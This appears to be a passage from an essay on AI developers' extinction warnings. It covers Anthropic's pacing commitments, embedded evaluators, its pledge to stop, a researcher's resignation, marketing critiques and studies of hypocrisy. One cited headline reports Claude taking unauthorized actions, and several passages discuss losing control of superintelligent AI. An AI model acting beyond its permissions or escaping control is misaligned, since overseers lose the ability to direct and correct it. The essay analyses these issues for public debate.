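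If all three meant it, none of them can say that the other two insist on racing, but each can still say that it doesn't trust them to slow down, which is the collective-action problem again. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic would pause only if the other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, so the agreement changed little without a way to check.

### Whether society has a say

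In the September essay, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But Anthropic still decides what to train and how much risk to accept on behalf of people who have had no part in the decision. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it. If he is right, Anthropic cannot decide alone that it may expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe.

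This complaint recalls Habermas's example of a group that shuts people out of a discussion and then reports that it has convinced itself. To match that example, Amodei would have to say something like, "We kept the public out of the discussion, and so satisfied ourselves that the public should bear this risk." He doesn't say that, and Anthropic's critics are free to argue, and do, though they have no power over the decision. Amodei's sentence is also narrower than it first appears, because he gives society a say in how people use AI but doesn't specify who decides whether to build it.

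Anthropic may therefore be failing to live up to what Amodei says, but he has not contradicted himself in saying it. It is also unsettled whether the rules of argument apply to a company's actions. The complaint can stand without those rules, because people ordinarily think that those who face a grave danger should have some control over it.

Amodei can reply that he is asking for laws that would restrict his own company, and so is offering the public a say through the normal legislative process. In June he proposed giving the government the power to block model releases, and in November he extended the proposal to internal training. He also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness.

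The strength of this reply depends on what Anthropic asks legislators for. A draft federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft left things out partly because the ideas in the September essay were so new. That explanation is believable a month after the essay, and by the end of November Amodei had outlined legislation that included pacing. Karpf, however, thinks Anthropic supports only rules that give it an advantage and will revise its proposals if they get in its way. If a bill that would slow Anthropic down neared a vote and the company still supported it, that would be good evidence against him.

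American legislation would give a say mainly to Americans. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies cannot govern them alone. The institute wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting testing standards. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China, because they can build dangerous AI. Under Habermas's principle, countries that cannot build it but would suffer if it went wrong would also have a say.

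Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He asks what would happen if everyone reasoned, as the safety-minded labs do, that AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. Habermas also judges a norm by what would happen if everyone followed it. If every lab that thinks it is the most careful is allowed to race, all of those labs will race, though at most one of them can be the most careful.

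*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he wants everyone to agree on a pause and would consider racing only after that had failed. This rule does much better when everyone follows it, because they all stop. Amodei's version is weaker because he offers to slow down with the others but regards stopping as undesirable.

### What Anthropic has changed

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. These are outside experts who have roughly the same access as an employee and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. They had begun work by the end of November. If other labs also used embedded evaluators, each lab would have a way to check whether the others were really slowing down.

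Karpf doubts that the evaluators will be independent. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who share an office with much better-paid Anthropic staff may end up applying for jobs there. The arrangement is still better than having nobody inside, but a law would make it more convincing.

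The other changes concern speed. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment.

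*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay full automation by about two months.

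These figures measure only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the pause could be worth more than three days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the company had just finished training other models and would have paused at this point anyway. That makes it harder to explain why Anthropic also moved staff. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related projects. Anthropic had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

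Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the changes pitifully small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will take Anthropic past the point where it can still stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. His main objection is that Amodei recommends a longer wait but will not adopt it alone. Häggström thinks anyone who may be on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay. Amodei would presumably reply that Anthropic could lose its lead during a long wait and leave the decisions to less careful companies. They would then be disagreeing again about whether Anthropic's presence makes catastrophe less likely.

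Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but says that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the November essay. The listing reveals little about Amodei's motives, because building frontier AI is very expensive and both a sincere believer in the participation argument and somebody who mainly wanted to be rich would raise money. But the listing has made it harder for Anthropic to stop, because its investors and employees now own shares whose price would collapse if it did.

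### The pledge to stop

Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment follows from the participation argument, because a careful developer has little to offer if nobody can build powerful AI safely.

However, the condition is very weak. A surgeon who gives an operation a 1% chance of success still believes that it could work. Anthropic's leaders could likewise think a catastrophe probable and continue without breaking the pledge. But the argument would fail long before safe AI seemed impossible. In the invented example, it fails as soon as Anthropic's presence adds more risk than it removes. A pledge that matched the argument would therefore be to stop if taking part was making things worse.

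Anthropic would clearly break its word if its leaders concluded that nobody could build AI safely and kept training frontier models. It would in effect do the same if they reached that conclusion and then rewrote the pledge. A rewrite is a real possibility, because Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic rewrote an earlier safety pledge so that it could race its rivals instead of delaying risky AI. Anthropic could continue after a serious accident, or after Amodei doubled his estimate of the risk, without breaking the current pledge.

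Outsiders can see a company's actions more easily than its leaders' beliefs, so they might learn of a breach only from an embedded evaluator or a whistle-blower. It is also unclear what Anthropic would stop. It could end frontier training but continue its research, much as it has during the present delay, or keep selling its existing models. For others to be able to check the pledge, Anthropic would have to say in advance which test results would trigger it, who would judge them, and what work would end.

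## The September 2026 warnings and whether conduct discredits a warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

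Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes later. He wrote that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* prints the two posts together.

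The next day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Within two days, three people had given warnings; one had left a lab, one had stayed at a lab, and Christiano had joined one.

### The same warning from someone who left and someone who stayed

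Coxon and Hubinger both think that AI could soon kill everyone, but their warnings differed. Coxon described what AI developers believe, with a deadline of about 2030. Hubinger gave his own belief, with a numerical estimate and a timeframe of ten years. They also disagree about whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly.

As with the May 2023 statement, the truth of the warning does not depend on who gives it. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon resigned, but they made the same claim, so it cannot be false for one and true for the other.

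Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is the fallacy of rejecting a claim because the person making it does not act on it. The fallacy is easy to spot when the danger is familiar. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would find the warning less worrying because he still worked for Boeing.

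*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, a psychology paper, argues that the fallacy is tempting because people mostly point out inconsistencies in others when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. A forecast of human extinction is a very threatening message. Still, a critic who wants an excuse not to listen may be right that the speaker is a hypocrite.

Conduct matters more when listeners have to take a speaker's word for a claim. Anyone can examine a published argument without knowing who wrote it. But Hubinger gave no calculation for his 10%, and people at the labs have seen models that the public has not. A listener who gives his estimate extra weight because of that access is relying on his honesty and judgement, and may reasonably ask whether he acts like someone who believes it.

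### What leaving or staying can reveal

Coxon and Hubinger had different jobs. Coxon did pretraining research, which makes models more capable, and could stop contributing to them by leaving. Axios reports that Coxon left to avoid contributing to a race between the two companies. Hubinger works on making the models safe, and if he left, Anthropic might build the same models with less safety work. Two people with the same fears could therefore make opposite choices. Someone who thinks safety research mainly makes a reckless company look respectable would expect Hubinger to leave too, but that is a disagreement about Anthropic, and Hubinger has stated his view on it.

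Resigning still tells a listener more than staying does. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that a researcher who gives such a warning believes it or doesn't. Suppose also that 60% of the sincere researchers would stay at their lab, along with 95% of the insincere ones. These figures are invented. When she learns that a researcher has stayed, the probability that he is sincere becomes

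(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%.

If he resigns, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89%.

Staying lowers her confidence only a little, from 50% to 39%, because many sincere people would also stay. Resigning raises it a lot, because someone who doesn't believe the warning has little reason to give up a good job over it. Anthropic's training delay is evidence of the same kind, though the company gave up much less.

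Both calculations are about whether the researcher believes the warning. To decide whether it is true, the listener also has to assess how well people at the labs can judge the risk. They know the models best, but nobody has a record of successful forecasts about human extinction.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's stock market listing made them rich. Nobody can offer Thomas that trade, so keeping his shares would not prove he was lying, but he could sell some and give the money to safety research or a campaign for regulation. If employees who talk like this keep everything, listeners have some reason to doubt that they meant it.

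### The claim that the warnings are marketing

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. It is very unlikely to have been both, because a blunder is something the company would have preferred him not to post.

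Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, thinks Coxon's denial misses the point. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Like Westerstrand and colleagues, he thinks AI attracts more money the more powerful it looks. He reasons that a technology that could wipe out civilisation can surely answer office email. In his view, the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not".

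Those last words make his claim more plausible but less useful to critics, because if a warning helps sales whatever the speaker intends, that help is not evidence of dishonesty. Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies seem to promise convenience when they pay to reach ordinary customers, so if warnings of extinction help them sell anything, it is probably shares.

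The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the warnings help attract investors. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because investors like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history and that this company is the responsible one. The timing is weak evidence, because investors usually take longer than 17 days to agree on a sum like that. The essay is therefore unlikely to have caused the deal, though Anthropic could have timed it to help.

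The magazine also finds Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, too modest for someone who thinks civilisation may be destabilised in a year or two. That was a fair reason for doubt, but it became weaker once he asked for government power to block releases. Despite its headline, The New Republic stops short of calling him a hypocrite. It describes the race as a structural tragedy, in which a company that stopped would lose its staff and investors while China carried on.

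AlgorithmWatch thinks the companies are trying to influence politicians. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but AlgorithmWatch argues that AI companies draw attention to possible future harms to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. It notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May 2023 extinction statement in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and some months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. These events fit the theory, but they also fit ordinary lobbying by companies that would have sought fewer rules even without the warnings.

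AlgorithmWatch adds that not even the nuclear industry tried to win favour by emphasising the risk of catastrophe. This can also be evidence that the AI companies are sincere, because businesses normally deny that their products are dangerous. Serazio gives the critics' best answer, which is that an AI system able to destroy civilisation would have to be extremely capable, whereas being more dangerous doesn't make a cigarette better.

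### Replies to the marketing claim

Most leaders of technology companies have played down the risk of extinction from AI. More of them would warn of it if doing so were simply good business. Asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals humans across the board, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has perhaps profited most from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. These statements are evidence against the idea that the whole industry invented the danger. They are weaker evidence against the idea that warnings suit Anthropic in particular, since a company that sells itself as careful benefits when customers think AI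 is dangerous.

Altman's record supports Alexander's point that the leaders' fears are older than their companies. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If the warnings were marketing, they should have grown stronger as he had more to sell. He may simply have changed his mind, or he may have said what suited him at each stage, which would make him unreliable but not a promoter of doom. Coxon says that many executives express their fears in private but tone them down for the press.

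David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. But he allowed, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that the companies' chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He said their reasons for building AI include the desire to make "tons of money" and the belief that somebody else would build it if they didn't. He thinks they are frightened and would like someone to end the race, but wrongly assume that nobody can. He believes governments could end it by restricting the supply of computer chips.

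Krueger's history shows that the companies did not invent the fear of extinction, but it cannot show that a particular executive shares it, because people can repeat a sincere, long-standing warning for dishonest reasons. Westerstrand and colleagues had the same difficulty judging whether the 2023 signatories were sincere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the dispute is mostly irrelevant. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they accept that some AI executives are two-faced and that the profit in a warning is weak evidence about how far to trust the person giving it, but they argue that it is no evidence about how a machine smarter than humans would behave. They advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI, so it is implausible that they were advertising for it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier, told the BBC the day after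 Coxon's resignation that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. A listener who disregards everyone with shares in an AI company can still hear much the same warning.

### How audiences treat advisers who ignore their own advice

People may well reject a warning because of the speaker's conduct even if they have no logical reason to. The closest experiments concern climate researchers. *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading researcher who advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six government policies. Someone in the audience then asked about the researcher's home. In half the versions he had a modest house and a low energy bill, and in the other half a large house and a high bill.

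Participants rated his credibility on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for the researcher with the modest house and +0.07 for the other. In an experiment published in 2016, the same team had found +0.55 and 0.00. The drop is large, but one of the six items in the scale asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. If everyone had switched from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that item alone, the score would have fallen by 0.33, which is three quarters of the 0.44 drop that Attari and colleagues observed. Some of what they call lost credibility is therefore participants noticing that his behaviour didn't match his advice.

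Support for five of the policies fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Support for the most popular one, renewable energy, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.07. So although people thought much less of the researcher, they thought only slightly less of what he recommended. In a second study, with 1,772 participants, a researcher who had cut his energy use regained most of his credibility.

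*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) found a similar penalty in two studies with 962 people. In the second study, participants found politicians' environmentally harmful conduct about half a standard deviation less acceptable if the politicians had also preached green principles. The penalty was smaller among people who supported climate policies. Reading about the hypocrisy did not significantly change how much participants chose to give to environmental charities.

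Living up to a warning doesn't always persuade people either. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. The researchers expected this to reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues at Yale proposed that condemning a misdeed signals that the speaker does not commit it, and that people dislike hypocrites because the signal is false. In the first experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read about characters who might cheat in an exam, take drugs in sport, miss a team deadline or be unfaithful. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when they had no information about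 how that character behaved.

In a later experiment, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned it than of someone who did it and lied about it. But "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, seemed no worse to them than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. Admitting to an unrelated misdeed did not help, which supports the theory that a confession works by cancelling the false signal.

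The philosophical paper *The function of hypocrisy norms* builds on this work and argues that objecting to hypocrisy helps keep a society's moral signals reliable. If that is right, the objection is worth making even when it doesn't refute the hypocrite's claim.

### From climate researchers to AI leaders

The heads of AI companies openly build AI, so nobody who hears Altman or Amodei warn about it thinks they abstain from building it. On Jordan's account, they should get much of the leniency that people show to honest hypocrites, if they are hypocrites at all. But Anthropic also presents itself as the responsible company. If Coxon is right that it is not acting responsibly, this self-presentation is the kind of false signal that people resent, and openly admitting that AI is dangerous does not correct it.

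The climate results probably apply in part to AI leaders. One who warns and builds is likely to lose credibility, and might regain some by visibly changing course. In one respect, AI leaders deserve harsher treatment than the researcher with the big house, because his energy use makes no measurable difference to the climate, while a leading lab's decisions may affect the risk. But the researcher was ignoring advice he had just given his audience, and Hubinger did not tell anyone else to resign.

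Polling suggests that many young Americans distrust the leaders. In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. More than three quarters did not trust Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 69% for Altman and 70% for Musk. Nadella, who says less about catastrophe, was the most trusted of the nine executives, at 35%. These results don't show that Amodei's warnings reduced trust in him, because the executives differ in many other ways, including how well young people know them.

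The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed American adults after the September warnings and found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% both distrust the leaders and share the fear. The poll did not measure whether people believed the leaders' warnings, and some respondents were surely worried already. But distrust of the people giving the warning has not led most Americans to dismiss the danger.

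The climate experiments tested policies such as a carbon tax, which the audience would have to pay, so their results may not apply to AI safety rules. Those rules fall first on the companies whose leaders are giving the warnings. A voter who thinks those leaders are reckless or dishonest has an extra reason to want such rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.
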